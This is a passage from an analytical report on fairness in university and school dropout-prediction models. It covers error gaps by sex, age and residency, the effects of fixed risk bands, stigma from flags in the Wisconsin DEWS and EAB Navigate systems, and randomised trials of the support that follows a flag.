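| All unsuccessful students left out of the High Risk band | 37% | 26% |

The model gives women fewer false alarms than men but misses a larger share of the women who will not complete. Among 100 domestic students of each sex, it would miss about nine women and nine men and give false alarms for about seven women and ten men. About 72% of flagged women and 76% of flagged men do not complete, so a flag is almost equally reliable for both. When precision is this similar and completion rates differ this much, the miss and false-alarm rates have to differ. Much of the gap in these error rates therefore results from the different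 completion rates of women and men, and would persist in most models of similar quality.

Even so, a woman who is about to drop out is considerably less likely to be flagged than a man in the same position.

The differences by age are larger. The model missed 61% of unsuccessful domestic students aged 36 to 40, compared with 20% of those aged 19 or 20. It missed 70% of unsuccessful international students aged 36 to 40. The paper's F1 scores imply that about 83% of the older domestic group completed their programmes, compared with about 55% of the younger group. Counting misses per 100 students would therefore hide the gap, because the model would miss about ten older students out of the 17 who did not complete, and about nine younger ones out of 45. The model has learned that older students usually complete and gives too little weight to signs that a particular one won't.

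Then come the bands. The college ranks students by their predicted chance of success and labels the top 50% Low Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the bottom 23% High Risk. In the rebuilt system, the boundaries fell at success scores of about 0.80 and 0.39. Combining the completion rates with the accuracy that the paper reports for each band gives a rough picture of 100 typical students:

| Band | Students | Complete | Don't complete |
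|---|---|---|---|
| High Risk | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Medium Risk | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Low Risk | 50 | 47 | 3 |

If only the High Risk band triggers intensive help, the system misses about 8 of the 26 students who won't complete and raises 5 false alarms. If staff also contact the Medium Risk band, it misses 3 but raises 27 false alarms.

Fixed percentages widen the gap between groups. An ordinary cut-off of 0.50 correctly flags an unsuccessful student with a success score of 0.45. But the High Risk band stops at 0.39, so this student falls in Medium Risk, which includes scores up to 0.80. If one group's unsuccessful students score between 0.39 and 0.50 more often, the stricter boundary leaves more of them out of the High Risk band. This seems to have happened to women. Before banding, the share of unsuccessful students the model missed was 8 or 9 percentage points higher for women than for men. After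 banding, 37% of unsuccessful women were outside the High Risk band, compared with 26% of unsuccessful men, a gap of about 11 points. McConvey and colleagues estimate that the difference means roughly 300 extra men a year receive intensive help.

International students gained in a similar way. Unsuccessful international students were 1.12 times as likely as unsuccessful domestic students to be in the High Risk band, a wider gap than the 1.08 the team calculated before banding. The band therefore also missed a slightly larger share of struggling domestic students than of struggling international students.

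By the paper's own measure, banding widened the gap between men and women in High Risk labels from 36% to 40%, so most of the gap existed before the college drew any bands. These figures support a milder conclusion about gender than the paper's claim that banding turns differences between groups into an indefensible rule for allocating help.

The paper gives the High Risk share as 94% for students aged 25 or under and 75% for those aged 36 or over, but doesn't make clear which students these percentages describe. They are probably shares of the students whom the model had already predicted to be unsuccessful. They can't be shares of all students, because the band holds only 23% of them, or of the unsuccessful students, because the model had already missed at least 18% of the younger ones. If the first reading is right, banding widened the age gap too, and by more than it widened the gender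 gap.

A fixed quota also doesn't adjust to the number of students who need help. Among domestic students, 33% didn't complete. If the college applied the 23% quota to them alone, even a perfect model would leave at least ten of every 33 unsuccessful students out of the High Risk band. Among international students, 15% didn't complete, so the same quota would produce at least eight false alarms for every 23 flags. A quota is appealing because it keeps staff workload predictable.

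McConvey and colleagues make another criticism of the Medium Risk band. Its scores were the least accurate, with an average squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.04 for Low Risk. Many students are in the band because the model is unsure about them, but advisers read the label as a moderate need for support. The team also found that both models relied heavily on the type and length of the programme. If the programme explains most of the risk, the college might do better to support everyone on the programmes with low completion rates. That would need no individual flags and could not miss anyone on those programmes.

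### Why the findings differ

Researchers can report very different gaps even when they use the same data and attribute. For disability in OULAD, Riazy and colleagues found ABROCA values between 0.002 and 0.017 for their four standard models and concluded that the measure had failed to detect the disparity. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* reports 0.10 for a model that used disability as an input. The results differ partly because Riazy's team subtracted one group's AUC from the other's, which can hide gaps. Their models were also accurate enough to rank both groups well, so a low value was correct even though the models flagged students in the two groups at different rates.

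The 2025 study also calculated MADD, which was 0.59 with the disability flag as an input and 0.32 without it. This means that about 29% of one group's scores would have to change to match the other group's when the model uses the flag, and 16% when it doesn't. About half of the difference remained without the flag because other inputs also differ between the groups.

Audit results also depend on which students are included. Opoku's team left out anyone without a click or an assessment, and Verger's team left out everyone who withdrew. If the excluded students come disproportionately from one group, both audits may understate that group's misses. Analysts must also decide how to handle incomplete records, and *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021) notes that few researchers had studied how such data preparation affects unfairness.

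Audits of models that use only enrolment data have also had mixed results. The Japanese model that Yanagiura and colleagues built predicted less well for at-risk students, while Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues found that their model at a Spanish university was about equally likely to miss dropouts in each group. The Japanese at-risk group combined several characteristics linked to poor results, which makes a gap more likely than it would be between, say, men and women. The Spanish test sample was so small that the audit could have missed a moderate gap.

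The OU recently tested several fairness measures on its live OU Analyse tool, which now supports over 200,000 students. According to DSIT, the team found that fairness varied over time and between groups of students, and recommends continuous monitoring instead of a single check. DSIT's summary gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the gaps were or which groups they affected. Some variation is to be expected, because the model has more marks to work from as a course goes on and many of the students who were hardest to predict leave.

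These differences make it risky to apply one university's result to another. A gap in misses between groups depends on their base rates, the quality of the model and the cut-off, all of which can differ between universities. The Philippine result is reassuring about a model that uses activity data in a population whose grades vary little by region, but it is weak evidence about a British university where pass rates in two regions are ten points apart.

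### What has had the least attention

Of the three attributes, region has been audited the least. Disability appears in both studies by Riazy's group, in Bayer and colleagues' study of OU students and in the OULAD studies from 2025. Deprivation appears in Opoku's study and the MADD studies, which all use OULAD, and in all of them it is uncertain which group is which. Of the studies here, only the Philippine one compares how well a model works in different places. Cohausz and colleagues included region when they compared predicted pass rates in OULAD, but only as part of an average over six background fields.

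Researchers have concentrated on ethnicity and gender. Verger and colleagues' 2024 review of fairness research in education describes studies that compare a model's accuracy between ethnic groups or between men and women, but none that compare it by disability, deprivation or region. The OU's own work has had a similar focus. In *Understanding the BAME awarding gap at The Open University* (2022), Fernandez, Hlosta and colleagues analysed OU Analyse's errors as part of a project on why Black, Asian and minority ethnic students receive fewer good degrees. Universities UK puts that gap at 13% across the sector, which helps to explain the focus on ethnicity.

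An audit may not use relevant data even when the college holds it. Centennial's model used funding status and first-generation status, the closest things to deprivation in its records, but the published comparisons cover only gender, age and residency.

An audit by region would be easier than one by disability. If an analyst tested a model on 30% of OULAD's records, each of the 13 regions would have about 400 students who failed or left, on average. With a miss rate of 25%, the margin of error for a typical region would be about four points either way. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one Centennial had between men and women. The region column has been public since 2017.

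## Does being flagged stigmatise students?

The right cut-off depends partly on how much a flag harms the student who gets it, and fairness audits don't measure that harm. If being flagged makes students feel judged, or makes staff think less of them, a lower cut-off harms more students, including those the model flagged correctly.

In *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization*, Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues (2023) apply a sociological definition of stigma to university risk models. By this definition, stigma exists only when one side holds power over the other and four things happen together: people label a difference, they link the label to undesirable traits, they separate "them" from "us", and the labelled people lose status or opportunities. They argue that a risk model can contribute to all of this. The words "at risk" place the problem in the student instead of, say, an underfunded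 school, and the university may then send the student to remedial classes or suggest a less demanding degree. The argument is based on earlier literature and includes no new data from students, so the paper explains how the harm could arise but not how often it does.

A flag could harm a student in four ways:

- The student learns of it and feels judged.
- Staff who see it expect less of the student.
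- The explanation on the staff member's screen names poverty, disability or place as the cause.
- It stays on the record and affects later advice about courses or funding.

The best-documented harm is to course advice, where the evidence comes from journalists. Evidence on the other harms comes mainly from theory, small sets of interviews and experiments on schoolchildren.

### When students find out

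Many students never learn that they have a label. McConvey and Guha (2024), in *This is not a data problem*, spent four months studying Centennial College in Ontario, whose risk model McConvey's team later audited. They interviewed 33 people, including four students, three professors and one adviser. The college sorts students into red, yellow and green groups without telling them. Even a professor who had worked there full-time since 2014 could only guess which data systems the college used.

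McConvey and Guha found that students don't know the categories exist, which is hard to reconcile with their fear that students will change how they study to avoid a bad one. The secrecy causes a different problem, because students can't correct a label they have never seen, whether the model has rated them red by mistake or green when they are struggling.

*Fairness Theatre*, a later study at an Ontario college, describes a composite student invented for illustration, a 19-year-old who is coping well. The model flags her because of her postcode, her funding and her family's lack of college experience, and she takes the adviser's contact as a sign that she doesn't belong. Her reaction is plausible, but nobody measured it.

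Reactions to being flagged are on record from Wisconsin, where the state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) ran a Dropout Early Warning System for about ten years. It scored pupils in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15, on their chance of finishing high school on time. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results as inputs. The model also used the pupil's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes", including race, so that it compared each pupil with similar ones. Eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches was another input. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils marked green, yellow or red.

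*We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (April 2023), Todd Feathers's investigation of the system for the American technology news outlet The Markup, reported that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. The three-quarters figure must refer to high-risk labels, since most Wisconsin pupils graduate on time and a model that was wrong about three-quarters of all pupils would be worse than guessing.

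Much of that error rate may come from the cut-off. Wisconsin DPI labelled pupils high risk if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. A pupil with a 70% chance of graduating on time could therefore be labelled high risk, and even with perfectly calibrated scores, seven in ten such pupils would graduate on time. Ignoring the margin of error, this cut-off makes sense if missing a pupil who won't graduate on time is about 3.7 times as harmful as flagging one who will, which is reasonable for a list that leads only to extra support. But most pupils labelled high risk will graduate on time, so a teacher who takes the label literally will be wrong about most of them.

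Two Black pupils at Cudahy High School near Milwaukee, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, learned of the system from Feathers, when they were already past the grades it covered. Townsend told The Markup that the state should use such figures to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Newton said that the label was unmotivating for pupils who were already struggling, and that he and Townsend had proved the algorithm wrong. Neither mentioned their own score. Their comments show that people resent such a label when they discover it, but not that the label affected anyone's results.

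The department told PBS Wisconsin that the system used past results to direct support to students who might need it. It withdrew the scores in October 2023. In a notice to school districts, it said it was pausing the system to explore tools that better met the current needs of staff and students (Wisconsin DPI, 2023). The notice did not mention race, errors or stigma, and was still on the department's website in August 2026.

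### What students accept, and what they may hide

Students do not reject data use outright. Jones, Asher and colleagues (2020), in *We're Being Tracked at All Times*, interviewed more than 100 undergraduates at eight American institutions. The students knew little about how their institutions analysed their data. They saw possible benefits but cared about when data was shared and with whom. Ifenthaler and Schumacher (2016), in *Student Perceptions of Privacy Principles for Learning Analytics*, surveyed 330 university students, who expected detailed, personalised dashboards but were cautious about sharing the data these required.

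Universities usually learn of a disability only if the student declares it, so disabled students have a choice that students from deprived areas lack. A student who thinks that declaring a disability will raise their risk score, or lower what tutors expect of them, can choose not to declare it. They could then miss out on extra time in exams and other support.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 disabled students would normally declare their disability, and that adding the disability flag to the model helps it find five more of those who are going to fail. If 20 of the 100 then decide not to declare, and going without support raises their failure rate from 42% to 58%, about three more of them will fail. That would cancel most of the benefit, even if every extra phone call prevented a failure. None of the studies above measured whether using the flag deters students from declaring,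 but a university could compare declaration rates before and after it tells students how it uses the field.

### What the message says

Staff who contact a flagged student can choose how much of the prediction to mention. They can refer to what the student has or hasn't done ("You haven't opened the week 3 material, can we help?") instead of passing on a judgement about the student that may be wrong ("Our model has identified you as at risk").

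*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of choice. The experiment involved 44 American pupils aged about 12 or 13 whose teachers had written critical comments on their essays. Some pupils also received a note saying that the teacher had high expectations and knew they could meet them. Others received a neutral note saying only that the comments were feedback. Among Black pupils, about 70% of those given the encouraging note chose to revise their essays, compared with 17% of those given the neutral note. Among White pupils, the shares were 87% and 62%. Each group had about a dozen Black pupils, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

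Large campaigns give less reason to expect wording to matter much. *Nudging at Scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) tested messages encouraging more than 800,000 American students to apply for financial aid. The messages didn't increase college enrolment, and changing their framing made no detectable difference. But these were reminders, which gave students little reason to feel judged. Wording may matter more in early warnings, which contain criticism.

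A university can cheaply test its message to flagged students by randomly sending each of them one of two versions. It should record replies from both the students who were struggling and those flagged by mistake, because a message that reassures students who are doing fine could make struggling students think their problem isn't serious.

### Do staff expect less of flagged students?

Research on teachers' expectations began with an experiment that raised them. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, tested children at a Californian primary school and told teachers that the results identified about one child in five as likely to make rapid progress, but they had picked the names at random. A year later, those children's IQ scores had risen by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 8.4 for the others. The difference came mainly from the two youngest year groups.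 It was 15 points in the first grade, but only seven of the named children were in that grade.

Later reviews found smaller effects. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments and found that the effect was largest where teachers had only just met the children, and close to zero where they had known them for more than about two weeks. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, concluded that the effects are real but typically small and more likely to fade than to build up, and that teachers' expectations may predict results mostly because they are accurate. But they thought strong effects might occur among students from stigmatised groups, which are the groups at issue here.

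A small average effect would still matter for students near a pass mark. If 100 flagged students would otherwise split evenly between passing and failing, and lower expectations reduced their marks by a tenth of a standard deviation, a typical effect in this research, about 46 would pass instead of 50. This estimate is rough because most of the experiments raised teachers' expectations of children, whereas an early-warning flag lowers staff's expectations of adults. Anonymous marking would remove one way in which expectations could affect results.

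A flag at enrolment reaches staff before they have met the student, when Raudenbush's finding about familiarity suggests their expectations have the most influence. Models also rely most on background at this stage, and their predictions are weaker. By the middle of a course, a tutor has read the student's work and has less reason to depend on the flag.

Some staff probably defer to scores more than others. At Centennial, the data team told the advising team that the combination of age, programme and season of application best predicted whether new students would succeed. This surprised the advisers, who had their own informal ways of spotting students in difficulty. A director there told McConvey and Guha that it was "hard to argue with" ten years of data. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of American college advisers who use risk predictions, found that advisers acted more independently.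 They often contacted students because of things the algorithm did not take into account, such as missed appointments or exceptionally difficult personal circumstances.

That study also shows how easily researchers could mistake help for harm. Students whom advisers urged to book an appointment went on to do worse, but the researchers attribute this to advisers choosing students who were already in trouble. Flagged students will do worse than everyone else whether or not the flag stigmatises them, so a university can't detect stigma by comparing the two groups. To measure the flag's effect on tutors' expectations, it could show the flag to a random half of tutors, while a separate team contacts every flagged student so that nobody goes without help. It could then compare the marks and comments given by the two groups of tutors.

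### When the explanation names a background

A tutor who sees only a student's colour rating has to guess the reason for it. Centennial's advisers could see a student's colour group but not the probability behind it, so the advising team built its own dashboard to find out whether, for example, a student was red because of falling grades or a winter start. Nobody could tell the advisers why the starting season mattered, so they couldn't design help around it.

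Listing the reasons for a flag creates a different problem if they include a deprivation band, a disability or a region. Andalibi and colleagues review research on spatial stigma, in which people are judged by the poor reputation of the place where they live. Detroit residents experienced this during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Listing "home area" as a reason for high risk could stigmatise students in the same way, and it will also be misleading for many of them, since plenty of people in deprived areas are not poor. Naming a disability could reveal it to a tutor who did not otherwise need to know. These risks follow from what the fields mean, but none of the studies here has measured how often they cause harm.

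The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction showed staff separate risk ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results, factors it called "malleable". Race and family income affected the overall score but had no separate rating. This avoided officially stating that a pupil's race had raised their risk, but it gave teachers an incomplete explanation of the score. In principle, a pupil could look fine on all four ratings and still have a worrying score, with no way for the teacher to know why.

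A state could also avoid labelling individual pupils by directing help to whole schools. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) describes research at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that data about schools or districts predicted dropout in Wisconsin as reliably as data about individual pupils. Juan Perdomo, who led the research, attributed this to the state's high segregation. Labelling a school could still harm its reputation, and struggling pupils at successful schools would be easier to miss. Most universities recruit from many areas, so they can't assume that a student's home area would predict outcomes as reliably.

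### When the label affects course advice

The harm is easiest to see when a risk score is used to advise students on what to study instead of to offer them help. Feathers's 2021 investigation, *Major Universities Using Race High Impact Predictor Student Success*, reports that more than 500 American universities used Navigate, advising software from the education company EAB. EAB trained a separate model for each university on two to ten or more years of that university's student records. It marketed the software as a way for universities short of money to keep students and avoid the cost of replacing them.

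Nearly all the universities that The Markup examined used race as an input, and at several it was a "high impact predictor", one of the variables with the most influence on the score. Universities chose which variables to include. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, said the option to use race was meant to highlight disparities and push universities to act on them, according to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021). At Texas A&M University, administrators did not know that their model used race.

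The software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of their White peers. The Markup had only totals for each group, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects real differences in outcomes between the groups and how much is error. The gap would matter less if each flag led only to an offer of tutoring.

Navigate also had a feature called Major Explorer, which showed advisers how a student's risk might fall if they changed subject. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students towards "easier" subjects and away from mathematics and science. Staff had rarely had training in interpreting the scores.

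The lower figure for another subject is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects how often earlier students with similar records finished that subject, and they may have had different interests or reasons for choosing it. A student who loves physics won't necessarily do better in a subject they didn't want. Here a false alarm can lead a capable student to miss out on a physics degree. So can a correct flag, if the student would have passed with tutoring. A struggling student the model misses gets neither tutoring nor a useful conversation about alternatives.

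The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that the universities reacted differently. Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models without race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst seemed to have hidden the scores from some users but would not confirm any change. The University of Houston changed nothing, and four other universities did not reply. EAB said it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its customers.

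Iris Palmer, who wrote a guide to these systems for the think tank New America, told The Markup that dropping race wouldn't necessarily help, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. She saw some value in the predictions if universities trained their staff and the software clearly explained each score. Removing race also leaves Major Explorer's comparison in place. A model that used deprivation or disability instead could steer deprived or disabled students in the same way.

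*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (2023) finds the acute risk from retention flags minimal, since the worst result is an ineffective intervention. It raises more concern about algorithms for admissions and course choice, which can restrict what students do. This distinction is useful, but Navigate put both functions in the same software. McConvey and Guha describe how Simon Newman, then president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, went further and proposed using predictive data to weed out students who were unlikely to graduate.

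Advisers steered students long before they had risk scores. Townsend's school counsellor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement (college-level) courses because her grades had dipped during a difficult year. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she told The Markup that she was enjoying both courses she took. Her account does not link the counsellor's decision to the state's system. Software could make such advice more common or more persuasive, but proving that requires comparing it with what advisers would have said without the software.

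In Wisconsin, the Berkeley researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label, who were otherwise very similar, to see whether the label changed graduation rates. A university could use the same method to test whether the label leads students to change subject. If students just inside the high-risk group left science noticeably more often than those just outside it, the label would be the likely cause. The university would need each student's score, the date an adviser first saw it and any later change of subject, all of which its own systems should already hold.

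## Does a flag lead to help that works?

The case for putting deprivation, disability or region into an early-warning model depends on flagged students benefiting. More accurate flags are no use to students if the help that follows doesn't work, and the evidence that it works is thin. A randomised trial at the Open University found that contacting students with poor prospects kept more of them on their courses. A Dutch trial found no gain from giving counsellors risk information, and British trials of cheaper contact found little or none. The largest study, of Wisconsin's schools, was inconclusive about whether the flags worked.

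### Flags in Wisconsin's schools

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used records of about 215,000 pupils whom the state had labelled low, moderate or high risk in eighth grade, at about 13 or 14, and who had since reached the end of high school. The labels sorted pupils by risk, with nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time, against 83% of the moderate group and just under 70% of the high-risk group.

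To test whether the label itself had an effect, the team compared similar pupils on either side of the cut-offs. Among 1,888 pupils near the high-risk cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to +7.1). A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles in the state, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

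The team left out districts that never logged in to see the scores, so schools that ignored the system don't explain the weak result. But schools could log in without helping the pupils who were flagged. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on a score and did not systematically collect data on the help that followed. The estimate therefore averages over good help, poor help and none. It also covers only pupils near the cutoff for the label, and the label may have had a larger or smaller effect on a pupil with a 30% chance of graduating.

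The scores also understated every group's chance of graduating, most of all for White pupils. Among pupils who really had an 80% chance, White pupils had scores of around 35% and non-White pupils around 60%. A school that worked up the list from the lowest score would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar pattern by disability and by eligibility for free or cheaper lunches, so the system was more likely to miss disabled and low-income pupils. This happened even though the model's inputs included race and family income.

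Two randomised trials in American schools, reviewed in the same paper, were also discouraging. In one, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grade averages had not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that this trial also reduced course failure. The other, a two-year trial in 41 schools, had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to follow most pupils to graduation.

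### Trials at universities

The best result for universities comes from the OU. Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues (2020), in *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention*, studied 630 undergraduates whom a model had given a low probability of completing their course. They randomly assigned 318 to receive motivational texts, phone calls and emails from support staff, and the other 312 to a control group. Retention was significantly better in the contacted group. A trial of this size reliably detects only large differences, and small trials that find a significant effect tend to overstate it.

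The trial shows that contact can help students with poor prospects. It doesn't show that the model picked the right students, because the team did not also contact students chosen in some other way.

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university in which an early warning system gave counsellors risk information about individual first-year students. The predictions were accurate, but the counselling they informed did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommendations on how to counsel students. At the OU, by contrast, a flag led to a planned set of messages and calls.

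TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024) reports two British trials in which Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities emailed all the at-risk students taking part and also phoned a random half. The calls made no measurable difference to later engagement or the number of further alerts, although students liked them and some felt that the university cared. Every student got an email, so the trials can't show whether the emails worked.

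The most recent trial, described in TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026), took place at the University of Staffordshire in autumn 2024. Of the first-years in it, 31% came from the most deprived fifth of areas and 27% reported a disability. Evaluators split 2,277 students at random into two halves. In weeks 5, 7 and 9, the university's app notified students in one half if their attendance had fallen below 60% over the previous two weeks. The trigger used no background data. The notification pointed students to their own engagement data and to support services.

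Two weeks later, attendance was 33.7% in the notified half and 32.9% in the other, a difference of 0.8 points (−1.6 to +3.2). Those averages include many students who never fell below 60% and so could not get a notification. Among the 660 who fell below it, the difference was 1.8 points (−3.6 to +7.1). The share of students who moved into the university's tiered support was about five points higher in the notified group, but this is the standard procedure for disengaged students, so the increase is not clearly a good sign. Notified students were no more likely to attend a support appointment. The university also failed to send the week 7 notification to 158 students who had just dropped below the threshold for the first time, which would weaken any effect.

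The notification's apparent effect on attendance was 8.7 points (1.9 to 15.4) greater for students from the most deprived fifth of areas than for those from the second-least deprived fifth. This is weak evidence because the evaluators reported 38 subgroup comparisons on logins and attendance. About two would pass the usual significance test by chance, and three did. The evaluators did not compare effects by disability.

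OU tutors who see weekly predictions choose how much to use them, so it is hard to measure how much the predictions help students. *Learning Analytics as a Weapon in the Fight Against Awarding Gaps* (Bayer, 2023) reports that more than a third of the university's educators use the system. *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues, 2019) examined how much 559 tutors used it. But a tutor who checks the predictions every week is probably attentive in other ways too, so their students might do better even without the predictions.

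In *Impact of Predictive Learning Analytics on Course Awarding Gap of Disadvantaged Students*, Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues (2021) studied the system's effect on gaps between groups in three science and technology courses with over 1,500 students. Even a well-run comparison of that size gives imprecise estimates for a minority group. If 15% of 1,500 students are disadvantaged, and half of those have tutors who use the predictions, the margin of error on the difference in pass rates between the two halves is about 13 percentage points either way.

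Some universities make much larger claims after introducing a system and seeing their figures improve. The Open University's *Using predictive learning analytics to improve student retention* credits its researchers' tools with cutting average first-year dropout at a Prague engineering faculty from 37% to 19%. Unless some comparable students went without the tools, the fall could also reflect changes in admissions or exams.

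According to Dutta's *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), Purdue University in Indiana reported better retention among students whose courses used its traffic-light system. Critics pointed out that students who took more of these courses were bound to be those who had stayed longer, since someone who leaves after one term can't take courses in the next three.

Dutta also describes Georgia State University, which tracks more than 40,000 undergraduates against about 800 risk factors. Its graduation rates rose and its gaps by race and income narrowed. But the university also hired enough advisers to reach a student within about 48 hours of an alert, and gave small grants to students who were on track but owed a modest balance. Dutta thinks the advisers and grants account for much of the improvement.

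More intensive help seems to achieve more, though the clearest evidence comes from outside universities. *Does intensive coaching reduce school dropout*, a randomised experiment in Dutch vocational education by van der Steeg, van Elk and Webbink, found that a year of coaching cut dropout from 17% to 10%, or one fewer dropout for every 14 students coached.

### High risk and a high chance of benefiting

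A student's estimated chance of leaving doesn't tell a university whom to help. For that it needs a different number, the change that help would make:

gain = chance of leaving without help − chance of leaving with help

McConvey and colleagues found that advisers at Centennial College read the model's predictions of who won't complete as showing who would benefit from support. These groups differ, because some students leave over problems an adviser can't solve, and some who stay are struggling.

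Suppose a university has 1,000 students and enough advisers to help 100 of them. One group of 100 students stopped studying weeks ago. Without help, 90 of them will leave, and advisers could bring back only three. Another 100 are one assignment behind. Without help, half will leave, but a call and an extension would keep 20 of those 50. The other 800 are doing well. Without help, 80 of them will leave, and calling all 800 would keep eight.

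| Who gets a call | Calls | Leavers called | Leavers not called | Students kept by the calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 at highest risk | 100 | 90 | 130 | 3 |
| The 100 who are one assignment behind | 100 | 50 | 170 | 20 |
| 100 students chosen at random | 100 | 22 | 198 | 3 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 220 | 0 | 31 |

A perfectly accurate risk model would give all 100 slots to students who have already stopped, and would keep no more students than picking names at random. A fairness audit using the usual measures, false alarms and misses, would also favour calling the highest-risk students. That policy produces 10 false alarms and 130 misses, and keeps three students. Calling students who are one assignment behind keeps 20, but produces 50 false alarms and 170 misses.

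The gain also depends on the kind of help offered. If half of the students who are one assignment behind are there because they can't afford childcare, a study-skills call may do nothing for them, while a grant might keep most of them enrolled. Data on deprivation or disability could therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve the risk estimate, but only if it predicts which kind of help works. None of the trials above has established that it does.

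Dutta recommends uplift modelling, which estimates how much each student would gain from help instead of their risk. This separates students who would stay only if coached from those who would stay or leave regardless. It needs records of many similar students who did and didn't get help, ideally from a randomised trial. If a tenth of the 630 students in the OU trial had a declared disability, each group had about 32 disabled students. The estimated gain for disabled students would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, too wide to show whether they benefit more or less than others.

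### When past help distorts the training data

Models are trained on the results of earlier students, some of whom staff had helped, so they can underestimate the risk to students who get no help. Suppose 200 students on a course miss the first assignment each year, and 120 of them (60%) would fail without help. One year, tutors phone all 200, and only 80 fail. A model trained on that year's results puts the risk of failing after a missed first assignment at 40%, because the calls worked. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags none of the next year's 200, so nobody phones them and 120 fail. Retrained on those results, the model puts the risk at 60% and flags such students again.

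Support given because of a student's background has the same effect. Extra exam time might bring the failure rate of students with a declared disability close to everyone else's. A model would then give the disability flag little weight, which is right only while the support continues. A manager who cut the support because of the low weight would be making a mistake that can't be detected from the data.

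Effective help makes an accurate model look less accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged students would have failed, and advisers prevent 20 of those failures. The records will then show 40 failures and 60 apparent false alarms, but 20 of those 60 students would have failed without help. If the help works better for one group, an audit will report more false alarms in that group. Perdomo and colleagues say that high-risk predictions should be "self-negating prophecies", meaning that the help they prompt should prevent the predicted failure. Dutta warns of the opposite case, in which staff offer less support to a student predicted to do badly, and the student fails as a result.

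Wisconsin's later models very probably learned from pupils whom earlier versions had flagged. The state trained its 2020–21 model on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and scores exist for the last three of those years. If flagged pupils received help that worked, their scores would look too pessimistic, as Wisconsin's were. But such help can't explain most of the error, since the scores were 20 points too low for some pupils and 45 for others, and the label may have raised graduation by about five points.

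OULAD does not record whether students received help. Da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, use "intervention-free" for data like this, where help may have been given but was not recorded. The OU was phoning flagged students by 2014, and its older enrolment model had made students of lower socio-economic status more likely to get a call. If the university was still using that model in 2013, students from deprived areas may look less at risk in OULAD than they would have been without those calls.

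A university can estimate more reliably how students would do without help if it leaves some of the choice of whom to help to chance. It could instead log who got help and when, then estimate risk only from students who got none, but staff tend to help the students in most trouble, so those left over are a poor guide to the rest. If a university phones 90 of every 100 flagged students, chosen at random, the other ten show what happens without a call. But if calls rescue 20 in every 100, about two of those ten would have been rescued by a call. When there are more flagged students than adviser slots, some will go without help anyway, so drawing lots among students with similar risks does much less harm.

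### Help without individual flags

In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, spending and local income. For each model, they then selected the 11% of 40,000 test pupils with the lowest scores, because the state labels about that share of pupils high risk.

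| | Individual scores | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores below the state average | 1.1 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual list includes more of the pupils who won't graduate on time, about 1,700 compared with about 1,400 on the school list. If a tenth of all the test pupils don't graduate on time, as in the state as a whole, the individual list misses about 57% of them and the school list about 65%.

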